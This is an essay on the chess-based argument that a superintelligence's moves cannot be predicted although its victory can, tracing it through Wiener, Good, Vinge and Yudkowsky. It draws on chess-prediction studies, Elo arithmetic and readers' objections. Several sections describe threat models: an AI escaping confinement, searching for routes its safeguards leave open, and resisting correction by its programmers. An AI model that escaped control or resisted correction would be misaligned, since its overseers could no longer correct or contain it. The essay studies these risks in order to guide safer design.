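# Unpredictable Moves, Predictable Victory: The Argument Against Plans to Outwit a Superintelligence

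## The argument and its origins

In chess, a spectator usually cannot predict a much stronger player's next move, but can predict with some confidence who will win. The standard example is Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985 to 2000, playing a weekend amateur.

The argument comes from some writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking, including planning and strategy. People facing such a machine would be roughly in the position of an amateur playing chess against Kasparov. They could be fairly sure that a superintelligence working against them would get its way, but they would have no idea how. A safety plan that works only if its designers guess the machine's methods in advance would therefore be a bad plan. Eliezer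 Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, is the writer most responsible for the argument. He built on an observation by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer.

### The four steps

The steps come from several texts written over about fifty years. In order, they are:

1. To predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, a person would have to match that agent's ability.
2. A person who knows the agent's goal can still predict that the agent will achieve it.
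3. If an AI's goal conflicts with the goals of the people guarding against it, the AI will look for whatever route their safeguards leave open.
4. Designers should therefore count a plan as failed if it needs them to foresee that route.

Step 1, often called Vinge's Principle, applies only to rich domains, which are settings, such as chess, that are too complicated for the weaker party to work out the best play. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to work out in full, so a child who has learned it properly will never lose at it, even to a superintelligence.

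Richness depends on who is playing and with what help. In 2007 a team under the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer completed a computer proof that perfect play in checkers ends in a draw. Checkers is no longer rich for anyone using their program, though it still is for two people playing without it. The boundary is harder to draw outside games. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes two examples from Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed. Human psychology looks rich because people understand it only in part, and the tricks that work on it have often surprised them. Chemistry looks much less rich because people know its rules well, and they can be confident that no amount of intelligence would let anyone make gold from lead using ordinary reagents.

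All four steps are in dispute. Some readers take step 1 further than Yudkowsky did and conclude that nothing about a superintelligence is predictable, including its victory. Others use the step to object to Yudkowsky's own project of building a Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose own goals are beneficial to people, as opposed to one that people hold in check from outside. These critics ask how anybody could know that they had built a friendly superintelligence if nobody can predict one.

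Step 2 applies only to someone who knows the goal. The rules of chess set a player's goal for the length of the game. No such rules set the goal of an AI system that has learned its behaviour from data, and it is an open question whether anyone can find out what such a system is trying to achieve.

In step 3, the AI looks for a way through, but it may not find one. Weaker players sometimes beat stronger ones, particularly when they start with more pieces or choose the game, and the human side may have capable AI systems of its own. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the capability gap, which is the difference in ability between the AI and its opponents after counting all the help the opponents can get. The step also assumes a conflict of goals, which can exist without hatred. An AI that was indifferent to people but had a use for things they need would look for the same openings.

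The objection in step 4 applies only to plans that fail unless their designers foresee the particular strategies the AI will try. It doesn't apply to a mathematical proof that a result holds whatever the opponent does, because such a proof doesn't require guessing the opponent's moves. The practical disagreement is over how many real safety plans actually offer that kind of guarantee.

### Deep Blue

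The usual illustration involving a machine is the six-game match in New York in May 1997, in which the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. It was the first time a computer had won a match against a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. Deep Blue was not a superintelligence, since it could only play chess. But within chess, its makers were in the position that step 1 describes, because they had built a player stronger than themselves and could not predict its moves. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, counts the match as practical evidence for unpredictability for this reason, writing that the developers could predict only that the machine would try to win.

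Deep Blue's programmers knew what the machine was trying to do in its 1997 match against Kasparov, but they did not know that it would succeed, because the two players were close in strength. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version by 4 to 2 in February 1996, and many chess experts expected him to win again. The match is therefore good evidence for step 1 but rather poor evidence for step 2. Confidence in step 2 comes from lopsided pairings like Kasparov and the amateur. (A game today between Kasparov and a good chess program would also be lopsided, in the program's favor.) Applying that confidence to a superintelligence assumes that the gap will be wide.

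### From Wiener's checkers machine to Vinge's wall

People worried about machines surpassing their makers well before anyone had a serious theory of superintelligence. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. The journal *Science* printed a warning under the paper's title that learning machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers".

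Wiener's main example was a checkers program that learned. A simple program of the period gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, added them up for each legal move, and played the move with the highest total. An opponent soon noticed how rigid this was. A learning program also paused from time to time to review past games, work out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and adopt them, so tricks that had beaten it earlier might now fail. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat its programmer, although it remained clumsy at finishing off a won game.

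Wiener also distinguished contests that have a complete theory from those that don't, and the same distinction now separates rich domains from the rest. Tic-tac-toe has a complete theory, but in 1960 chess and checkers did not. Neither did war or business competition, which Wiener thought were the contests people actually cared about.

But Wiener's reason for alarm in 1960 was different from step 1. He supposed that people could probably understand any machine's behaviour sooner or later, and expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. He worried that a machine could finish its work before its operators had grasped what it was doing, so that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Speed alone is enough to cause this problem, even without superior intelligence. Wiener's advice still anticipates Friendly AI, because he said that people who cannot step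 in quickly enough should make quite sure that the purpose they give the machine is the one they really want.

The argument takes its idea of a superior intelligence from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In 1965 he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is close to what people now mean by superintelligence. Five years later he responded to the suggestion that operators could simply cut the power. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes his reply that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, favour older men who had no fear of losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machine's "motivation".

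Good's 1970 reply reaches step 3 and comes close to step 4, but he doesn't suggest that his list must be incomplete. He was trying to guess the machine's tricks, and an ultraintelligent machine would presumably think of something better than hiring elderly operators. Julius Lukasiewicz made the missing point in 1974 when, as lukeprog records, he called it unlikely that "a merely intelligent man" could predict what an ultraintelligent device would do to the world.

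Vinge ran into the same difficulty when writing fiction. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls planning a story in 1962, as a high-school senior, about the first man to link his mind directly to a computer. His younger sister heard the plot and said it sounded pretty dull, apart from the chimpanzee on which the scientists tried the link first. So Vinge wrote the chimpanzee's story, and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog* magazine, bought it. Vinge planned to write the "important" story, with the human hero, next.

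Vinge never wrote it. He once attempted a story of that kind, but his editor, Campbell, rejected it, telling him, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." It is easy to see why the chimpanzee story had sold. A human author can still imagine the mind of an ape with a computer in its head, but has no basis for imagining the mind of a human given the same enhancement.

By 1982 Vinge was calling the problem the "singularity". In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in Lightspeed magazine, he describes borrowing the word from the physics of black holes, which let very little information out, and telling a panel at an AI conference that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". Mark Twain, brought to the present by time machine, could learn his way around in a day or two. Vinge thought that people who lived through the arrival of superhuman minds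 without joining them would be more like a goldfish, to which nobody could explain the present.

Vinge (1993) gave the fullest statement in *Technological Singularity*, a talk at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He expected greater-than-human intelligence some time between 2005 and 2030, and thought that science-fiction writers had been the first to feel it coming, because they extrapolated for a living. More and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond the wall.

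In the same talk, Vinge dismissed the idea of keeping a superhuman mind locked up because it would surely find a way out, though he did not say how. He had predicted a result beyond his own wall without predicting the moves that would lead to it. If the wall were really opaque, nobody could see that a superintelligence would win, either.

### Yudkowsky's revision

Yudkowsky's early work was mostly about what to build. *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document from 2001, dealt with designing benevolent goals. A few years later, he openly disputed the idea of the wall in an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research organisation he had helped to found (MIRI, 2007). He sorted talk of the singularity into schools and named Vinge's the Event Horizon. In its strong form, this school argues from chess that a person must play at Deep Blue's level to know where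 it would move. Likewise, it holds, a person must be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do, so the future after such an intelligence appears is "absolutely unpredictable".

The conclusion after the last "so" does not follow, because the premise is only about what the machine will do, move by move, while the conclusion is about everything that happens afterwards. *Event horizon thesis*, an article on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that being unable to always say what a superintelligence would do does not rule out every prediction about it. Deep Blue's programmers are a counterexample, because they could not predict its moves but knew that it would not try to lose.

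The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made a similar point against Vinge, in a comment that Yampolskiy reproduces. Bostrom reasoned that because people will create the first superintelligence, they may be able to influence its values, and that it could use advanced technology to make the world conform to those values. Anyone trying to predict the world after the singularity should therefore start by asking what the superintelligence's creators will want.

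Yudkowsky put this in terms of chess in 2008. The essay *Belief in Intelligence* argues that we can predict the outcome of Kasparov's games because we know what he is trying to achieve. A spectator who knows this and trusts Kasparov's skill doesn't need to predict his moves. Unlike Vinge's wall, this picture lets anyone who knows an agent's goal predict where it will end up, even though nobody can predict how it will get there. This made the goal the thing for a designer to work on. A Friendly AI would also surprise its makers at every turn, but they would be glad of the outcome if they had chosen its goal well.

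## Unpredictable moves, predictable results

### The imitation argument

Suppose an amateur could predict the move Deep Blue would make in any chess position. The amateur could then play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move each turn. Amateurs can't play that well, so they can't predict its move in every position. This is the imitation argument for Vinge's Principle, and Yampolskiy has recast it as a formal proof by contradiction.

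The argument concerns a general skill. To play as well as Kasparov, a person would need to know what move he would make in any position that came up. Memorising his moves from a published game would not help in the next one.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification that the predictor works "without machine aid". Deep Blue was a program, so anyone with a copy and the right hardware could find its next move by running it. A reader of the page objected that the hardware is unnecessary, because a person could work through the program's instructions with pencil and paper. The reader concluded that the principle holds only when time is short.

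This is correct, but it barely weakens the principle. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions per second, so a person checking one position per second would need over three years to reproduce one second of its search. Anyone patient enough to do this on paper would be playing chess at Deep Blue's level, as the imitation argument requires.

Running a copy is also less useful outside chess. Everything that affects Deep Blue's choice of move is visible on the board or the clock. An AI working in the world would react to messages, prices and camera images that do not exist yet, so its makers could have a perfect copy and still not know what the original would do next month.

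Equal strength is necessary for perfect prediction, but it isn't enough. Yudkowsky noted that predicting an opponent exactly also requires foreseeing the opponent's mistakes, which is a problem of psychology more than of chess. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) measured how hard this is by checking how often various chess programs would have made the same move as the human in online games. The players were rated from 1100 to 1900, on a site where the average was 1525. Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, matched the humans only 33% to 41% of the time, although it plays far better chess than any of them. Maia, a program trained on human games, reached almost 53%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) has since reported 57.1% on a different set of games, which is the best result so far.

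Monroe and colleagues point out that even an ideal model of Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine, would score well under 100% at predicting its moves in training games, because some positions have several best moves and the engine chooses partly at random.

So strong players can't fully predict weak ones either. But someone can improve a model that predicts amateurs' moves without making it any better at chess, while a model of Deep Blue that keeps improving must eventually play like Deep Blue.

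### How much a weaker player can predict

The imitation argument rules out predicting every move, but a weak player could still predict many of them, and the same data can be used to estimate how many. A weak player guessing a strong player's move will usually pick the move that looks best, which is also the move the weak player would make. The rate at which their moves agree is therefore a fair estimate of how often the weak player would guess correctly. By this measure, players rated around 1100 would have guessed the move of the strongest Stockfish setting in the study about 36% of the time, and players rated around 1900 about 41%.

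McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also compared the programs with one another. The version of Maia that imitates 1100-rated players chose the same move as Stockfish in 42% of positions, and the same move as the strongest version of Leela in 57%. Stockfish and Leela agreed in only 47%, although both are far stronger than the amateurs Maia imitates. Maia and Leela have closely related designs, which may partly explain why they agreed more often. Evidently, two excellent players can often choose different moves, so a person could equal Deep Blue at chess and still be poor at guessing its moves.

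These figures leave out the first ten half-moves of each game, which people tend to play from memory. Even so, they probably overstate how well a weaker player can foresee a stronger one's moves, because some correct predictions are of obvious moves. All the programs predicted human moves better in positions with only one good move, and that move is often obvious, such as recapturing after the opponent takes a piece.

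There also seems to be a limit to how well a player can predict a stronger player's moves without mastering the game. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) cites a neural network that picks Stockfish's top move 63.5% of the time and plays at grandmaster level against people online. That figure comes from different positions and a different Stockfish setting, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 42% above. But it suggests that a grandmaster agrees with Stockfish more often than an amateur does by perhaps 20 percentage points, and that the moves in that gap matter a great deal.

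Some features of a chess move are much easier to predict than the exact move. Yudkowsky, who said he played about two games a year, could still make some predictions about Kasparov. Kasparov was more likely to open by advancing the pawn in front of his king than the one in front of his king's knight. He would not make a move that let Yudkowsky checkmate him on the next turn. He would probably not leave his queen where Yudkowsky could take it, but Yudkowsky was less sure of this because Kasparov might have a reason for the sacrifice that he hadn't seen.

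Other predictions need no knowledge of chess. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* discusses cases where people cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in their minds. A novice facing a modern chess program is in this position, because the program may do things on the board that the novice can't imagine. But the novice can be quite certain that the program won't knock the board over, because it has no arm and its skill at chess doesn't give it one.

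### Knowing the goal

If an amateur can't predict Kasparov's exact moves, it isn't obvious what believing that Kasparov is a great player amounts to. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky makes the question harder by giving Kasparov an opponent called Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not a contender for world champion. Yudkowsky is far too weak a player to tell the two men's chess apart. To predict either man's next move in a given position, he could only pick the best move he can find, so he would give the same answer for both. Yet he thinks Kasparov is better. Since this belief doesn't change his guesses about the moves, it must change what he expects about something else.

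He answers that it affects how he expects the game to end. He sorts all possible final positions into wins for Kasparov, wins for Mr. G and draws, and assigns more probability to the wins for Kasparov. Each class contains a vast number of positions, so this is a vague prediction, but a loss or a draw for Kasparov would count against it.

In the essay's other example, Yudkowsky is visiting an unfamiliar city and a local friend drives him to the airport. At each junction he has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on. But he is confident that they will arrive at the airport, and he would have been just as confident if the friend had lived in another part of town and taken a completely different route.

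This is an unusual sort of prediction because Yudkowsky can predict the car's last stop but none of its turns. By contrast, if a coin shows heads and somebody turns it over once a minute, we can work out that it will show heads after 100 minutes, and we can use the same rule to find its state after 37 minutes or any other number. Yudkowsky doesn't need to know where the journey starts, only that the friend wants to get him to the airport, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to follow it.

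Yudkowsky calls the friend and Kasparov "optimization processes", his term for anything that steers the future towards a small set of outcomes. One difference between them matters for the argument about AI. The friend has no opponent and only has to be competent, but Kasparov has to be better than Mr. G, who is trying to stop him. A spectator's confidence in Kasparov should depend on how much better he is.

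Chess players have a standard way of putting a number on this. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results, and it estimates the stronger player's expected score in a game as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where *d* is the difference in ratings. A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. Equal players can each expect 0.5. If Mr. G's rating were 200 points below Kasparov's, Kasparov could expect 0.76. An advantage of 400 points gives 0.91, and 800 points gives 0.99.

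An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it isn't quite the same as the chance of winning. A player who scores 91 points in 100 games might have won 91 and lost 9, or might have won 82, drawn 18 and lost none. With an 800-point rating gap, the weaker player has very little chance of winning or drawing.

Predicting the moves that lead to such a result is much harder. The table below gives the chance of correctly predicting 40 moves in a row, assuming that the guesses are independent and each has the same chance of being right.

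| Who is guessing | Chance of getting one move right | Chance of getting 40 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1100-rated player, guessing Stockfish's moves | 0.36 | 1 in 6 × 10^17 |
| 1900-rated player, guessing Stockfish's moves | 0.41 | 1 in 3 × 10^15 |
| Maia (1100 version), guessing Leela's moves | 0.57 | 1 in 6 billion |
| Grandmaster-level network, guessing Stockfish's moves | 0.635 | 1 in 80 million |
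| Imaginary expert | 0.9 | 1 in 68 |

The guesses in a real game are not independent, so the huge numbers at the top of the table are only rough. Some games consist largely of forced exchanges, and a spectator would predict every move of those games far more often than the averages imply. Even in the bottom row, though, someone who was right about nine moves in ten would predict every move of a game only once in 68 games, while a spectator who knew only the two players' ratings could be fairly sure who would win.

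A sceptic could reasonably object that this comparison is unfair, because a game has only three possible results but an astronomical number of possible move sequences, and coarse outcomes are easier to predict than detailed ones. Forecasters who can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next July can still say that July will be warmer than January. To show that this doesn't fully explain the difference, Yudkowsky needed two players whose moves were equally hard to predict but whose results differed in how predictable they were.

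### The randomized player

He got them through calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration is easy and doesn't require much knowledge. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, an amateur can be calibrated by giving each a 1 in 37 chance, since exactly one of them will happen. A better forecaster is also discriminating, giving high chances to things that happen and low chances to things that don't. Someone who answers ten quiz questions with 90% confidence and gets one wrong is no better calibrated than someone who answers with 80% confidence and gets two wrong, but the first person knows more.

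Suppose Yudkowsky assigns, for each chess position, a calibrated probability to every move Kasparov might make. A computer then plays by choosing its moves at random with those probabilities. Yudkowsky named this player Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov, or RYK. (Arbital has a version based on Deep Blue, called RandomBlue.) On every turn, Yudkowsky's forecast is the same for RYK as for Kasparov, but he expects to lose badly to Kasparov and beat RYK easily.

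He is right to expect this, because all of RYK's chess knowledge comes from Yudkowsky, and RYK doesn't always use it. Yudkowsky always plays the best move he can see, while RYK plays that move only some of the time and occasionally plays one he thought was terrible. Even a 1% chance of a disastrous blunder on each turn would give RYK about a 33% chance of making at least one in 40 moves.

Kasparov's moves can fit the same forecast as RYK's without his play suffering. Suppose there are 100 positions in which Kasparov could sacrifice his queen. The sacrifice wins the game in two of them and just loses the queen in the other 98. An amateur who can't tell which are which gives Kasparov a 2% chance of sacrificing in each position. Kasparov can tell, and he sacrifices only in the two where it works, so the amateur's forecast is perfectly calibrated. RYK, playing the same 100 positions, also sacrifices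 its queen about twice, so it surprises the amateur as often as Kasparov does. But it picks the positions at random, and each sacrifice has a 98% chance of throwing the game away.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had contradicted himself here. He had written that RYK would sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov would never make. But if he was sure Kasparov would never make them, they argued, he should have given them zero probability, and then RYK would never make them either. His own example, a bad opening move, is open to this objection, since every game starts from the same position and he could have looked up how often Kasparov opened that way. The objection doesn't apply to the queen sacrifices, because the amateur can be sure that Kasparov will never make an unsound sacrifice and still not know which sacrifices are unsound.

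RYK chooses each move afresh, without carrying over a plan from the previous one. Many strong chess programs have worked in much the same way, and they play well because each move they choose is good, so the lack of a plan isn't RYK's problem either.

### Why the two beliefs can differ

A person with unlimited computing power could not hold both beliefs. Let *p*(*m* | *s*) be the chance of move *m* in position *s*. The chance of a complete game is the product of the chances of its moves, and a player's chance of winning is the sum of those products over all the games the player wins. If Kasparov and RYK have the same *p*(*m* | *s*) in every position and face the same opponent, they must have the same chance of winning.

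Strictly speaking, then, Yudkowsky's beliefs are inconsistent. He can hold them only because he can't do the sum. Nobody can, since there are vastly more possible games of chess than atoms in the observable universe. Someone who could calculate on that scale could also work out which two of the 100 queen sacrifices were sound. They would give those two a chance near 100% and the others a chance near zero, and a randomized player built from that forecast would play about as well as Kasparov.

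The inconsistency is harmless because Yudkowsky's two beliefs rest on different evidence. He predicts the moves from his own small knowledge of chess, but he predicts the result from knowing that Kasparov wants to win and has a long record of doing so. The evidence about the result is much better, and it would be foolish to ignore it just because he can't derive the result from his guesses about the moves. Arbital's name for this state of mind is Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a capable agent will do next but confident of the result it will bring about.

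This also answers the sceptic who thought the prediction was easy only because it was coarse. "Kasparov wins" and "RYK wins" are equally coarse, and the amateur's forecasts of the moves are the same for both players. The two predictions differ only in what the amateur knows about how each player chooses.

A surprising move is therefore bad news for the amateur when it comes from Kasparov and good news when it comes from RYK, and in Yudkowsky's telling he groans at the first and chuckles at the second. When Kasparov makes a move to which the amateur gave almost no chance, he has compared the available moves and preferred this one to the one the amateur thought best. The move is probably much stronger than it looked, and perhaps stronger than anything the amateur had considered, so the amateur's position is worse than it seemed. When RYK makes the same move in the same position, the computer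 has drawn it by chance. The amateur had good reason to rate the move poorly and can expect to win sooner.

He also says that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. This holds as long as the opponent's brilliant moves are more common than their mistakes. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that a master plays a deep move that looks like a blunder once in 50 moves, and really blunders once in 500. When the amateur sees an apparent blunder, the odds are 10 to 1 that it is a deep move. Against another amateur, who blunders once in 50 moves and finds a deep move once in 500, the odds are 10 to 1 that it is a blunder. A player who picks legal moves at random is harder to predict than Kasparov but loses to almost everybody, so strange behaviour is a warning only when there is already some reason to think the opponent is superior.

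### Pinballs and thermostats

Several readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that a predictable end to an unpredictable path was remarkable. One of them asked, "Is gravity really such a genius?" and gave the example of pinball, where it is very hard to calculate how the ball will bounce off the bumpers, but everybody knows it will finish in the hole at the bottom.

Another reader replied by imagining a simpler machine, made of tubes with junctions where a ball falls left or right at random. Someone who knows the chances at each junction can prove from them alone, without assuming the ball has a goal, that it will reach the bottom. This doesn't work for Kasparov, because RYK has the same chances as he does at every move, as far as the amateur can tell, and it loses. To predict that Kasparov will win, the amateur also has to take into account that he is trying to.

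Planning also differs from gravity in allowing a loss now for the sake of a gain later. A third reader pointed out that a chess master will give up a queen to win the game, whereas water doesn't flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot afterwards. Someone brought up superfluids, which can climb out of a container, and was told that even a superfluid doesn't move to a higher energy state in order to reach a lower one. The same difference appears when there is an obstacle. If someone plugs the hole in the pinball machine, the ball comes to rest against the plug, but if the police close a street, the friend driving to the airport takes another.

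In a similar exchange, one reader suggested that nature is always optimizing for entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and that this is why a gas spreads out to fill a room. But almost all possible arrangements of a gas are spread out, so someone who is almost certain of finding it that way has predicted hardly anything. By contrast, a player who made random legal moves would almost never beat a grandmaster, so someone who predicts that Kasparov will beat one is telling us a good deal about Kasparov.

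A more serious objection came from a reader who argued from control theory, the study of devices that hold some quantity at a chosen value. With a thermostat set to 20°C, the reader could predict the room's temperature indefinitely but not when the heating would switch on, because that would depend on the weather and on how many people were in the room. Unlike the pinball, a thermostat copes with obstacles. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer and the room returns to 20°C. On this view, Kasparov, the friend in the car and the thermostat all do the same unmysterious thing, which is to take whatever action will bring about a fixed result in the circumstances.

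The same reader thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated how unusual this kind of prediction is. Yudkowsky had contrasted it with the ordinary method of imagining the present and running it forward step by step, as in a model of the Solar System. But people constantly predict each other from stated goals. When several people say they will be at a meeting on Saturday, anybody can predict that most of them will be there without knowing where they live or how they will travel. The reader added that even astronomers can skip the intermediate steps by fitting a formula to a planet's orbit and then correcting for the pull of its neighbours.

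Most of this seems right, and Yudkowsky had already conceded some of it. He wrote that "intelligence" was too narrow a word for what he was describing, and he gave natural selection as another example, since biologists can't predict the exact form of the next organism. People can predict a result from a goal in many goal-directed systems, including some with very little intelligence.

The thermostat's actions are hard to predict for a different reason than Kasparov's. The thermostat follows a simple, known rule, so anyone who knew the room's temperature at each moment could say exactly when the heating would come on, without any special skill. All the uncertainty is about the weather and the guests. In chess, the amateur can see the entire position and still doesn't know which move Kasparov will choose. The imitation argument applies only to cases like chess, where the predictor would need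 more skill and not just better information about the surroundings.

So predictable results are not unique to intelligence, but superior skill does make moves hard to predict, whether or not that skill deserves to be called intelligence. In a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) dismissed Deep Blue as "an autonomic process that happened to play chess" and attributed its victory to brute force. That description may have been fair, but Kasparov still lost to Deep Blue, and an amateur couldn't have predicted its moves.

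To predict that the thermostat will keep a room at 20°C, a person has to know both that it is set to 20°C and that the boiler is powerful enough for the winter. People usually know the boiler is powerful enough because it has coped with earlier winters. Spectators likewise trust Kasparov to win because he has beaten so many good players, and his Elo rating summarizes that record. A superintelligence would have no such record against the people trying to stop it.

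## The case against plans that depend on anticipating the AI

Nobody has seen a superintelligence defeat safeguards, so writers who expect one to do so have had to rely on arguments. They have made several since 1993, and the earliest do not involve chess.

### Vinge on confinement and rules

In his NASA talk *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) answered Eric Drexler, an engineer and early writer on nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and were dangerous, but he thought people could physically confine such a machine, or build rules into it, and then examine its results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

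To show why physical confinement would fail, he asked his audience to imagine that masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner have shut them in a house with limited data access to the outside. He had little doubt that the prisoner would get free over a period of years. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's life takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and one of their days gives the prisoner more than 2,700 years to think.

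The prisoner in this story is an ordinary person who thinks very fast, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". The argument is about speed, as Wiener's was, and it doesn't need Vinge's Principle, because the masters are as clever as the prisoner and could work out everything the prisoner does if they had the time. Vinge knew that speed has limits. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight by living through a thousand years at high speed. He thought a better kind of mind would differ profoundly from a fast human one, though he found it hard to say how. His case against confinement relies on neither that difference nor the opaque wall he described elsewhere in the talk.

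Vinge had a different objection to Drexler's built-in rules, which resembled the laws that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so human competition would favour the more dangerous machines. He had already argued that automation brings such economic and military advantages that a law against it only ensures somebody else gets it first. His objection depends on competition between developers, not on a superhuman machine finding loopholes in the rules, so an agreement that all developers kept would answer it completely.

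### "You've already lost"

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, objected to the "adversarial attitude", his term for treating an AI like a person we suspect of planning a betrayal. He wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," and complained in section 4.7 that people with this attitude pile safeguards on safeguards for situations that could arise only long after the AI had begun to go wrong.

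If a fault in an AI's design leaves it pursuing something other than people's good, containing it may keep it from acting on the wrong goal for a while. But containment doesn't fix the fault, and it takes up time that engineers could have spent correcting the goal.

Yudkowsky also thought that the adversarial attitude involves mistaking an AI for a human. Our ancestors lived in tribes where politics helped to decide who ate and who found a mate, so they evolved a tendency to resent low status and to overthrow the chief when they could. An AI has no such ancestry, and an instinct as complicated as resentment will not appear in its code by accident. He accepted that an AI might still try to exterminate humanity, and guaranteed only that it would not make speeches about how humans had had their time, as "Evil Hollywood AIs" do.

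He wanted to replace control with what he called unity of will, in which the AI arrives on its own at the wishes its makers would have. In his example, someone who decides to cross the street doesn't worry about misreading that decision as an order to pave the street over, because the wish and the understanding of it come from the same mind.

None of this depends on chess. Yudkowsky mentions Kasparov and Deep Blue a few pages earlier, in a list of advantages an AI might have over people, but not to argue that a stronger player is unpredictable.

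Yudkowsky gave a separate reason for distrusting constraint early in the document. He ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such solutions might work for a time but "will fail utterly in the long term". He also called it "conservative" to assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force, using the word in the engineer's sense. A conservative accountant planning a toll bridge assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay to cross, while a conservative engineer assumes that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Designers of a Friendly AI should likewise plan for a very powerful machine that could hide its hostile thoughts, because a design that is safe in that case is probably safe for a weaker machine too.

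On this reading, the claim that an AI would defeat its safeguards is a safety margin, which a designer can adopt without being sure the claim is true. Yudkowsky did think a rapid rise to superintelligence was the most likely course of events. The document comes closest to the later argument when he remarks that "The future always has one surprise you didn't anticipate". But he was telling engineers to leave plenty of room for error, and such a surprise needn't come from an opponent.

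### Ends instead of means

The chess example comes from a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. In the chapter, Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who is convinced that a political system such as communism would make people happy, and who builds an AI to put it into practice. If the programmer is as wrong as the first communists were, the AI will carry on anyway, because it was given a fixed decision and no way to reconsider it when the evidence changes.

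Yudkowsky thinks the programmer's mistake is to program means instead of ends. Someone who built a chess machine by typing in particular moves would make the same mistake, since the machine could never play better than its programmer. To build a better player, the programmer has to write a search for winning moves and accept not knowing in advance which moves it will find. The chess comparison is therefore advice about building something useful, where getting a good answer requires giving up predictability.

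In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers should then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky replies that such a machine might behave well while its programmers could still outthink it, then fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces once it had the power. If the programmers tried to correct it then, it might resist, and if it were smarter than a human it would "probably win". Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky's analogy with an image-recognition program doesn't hold for machines that learn from reward in general, and that Hibbard had already replaced the proposal in 2004.

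The chapter does not conclude that nobody should plan to control a smarter AI by predicting its moves. That conclusion is easy to reach by combining the chapter's two parts, which are that nobody can predict a stronger player's moves and that a smarter AI may resist correction.

### Where the two lines meet

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* does bring them together. It proposes that an advanced AI should be designed so that the people operating it never come into conflict with it. The article is undated, but it was probably written around January 2017, when Yudkowsky last edited a companion piece, *Niceness is the first line of defense*.

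Its opening argument continues the one from 2001. Everything an AI does follows from a design that people chose, so if the AI is looking for ways to hurt them, they have already made a mistake. Arbital compares them to someone who builds a toaster and then adds a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast.

The article then gives a reason that was missing in 2001. It treats an AI as a search through possible strategies, and considers a plan to let the search run but ensure that it finds nothing harmful. The designers have to worry that the search "considers some class of strategies we didn't imagine". Even if they had blocked every harmful strategy, it would be hard for them to be confident of that. Listing surprising strategies wouldn't reassure them, because they can only list strategies that people have thought of.

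Somebody may have made this connection earlier in a less prominent text, but Arbital doesn't derive its rule from the imitation argument. The four-step argument from Vinge's Principle to the rejection of plans that depend on anticipating the AI is a reconstruction. Each part appears in Vinge's or Yudkowsky's work, but none of these texts contains the whole argument.

Arbital describes the AI's search as "potentially weird or superhuman", and the word "weird" extends the argument to some machines that are not superintelligent. Its article on cognitive uncontainability notes that an AI can be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, because it looks for solutions where people find it hard to look. Most stories about algorithms that astonished their programmers fit this description. It would be unwise to rely on predicting what such a machine will do, but there is less reason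 to expect it to win, since the randomized chess player was also unpredictable and lost.

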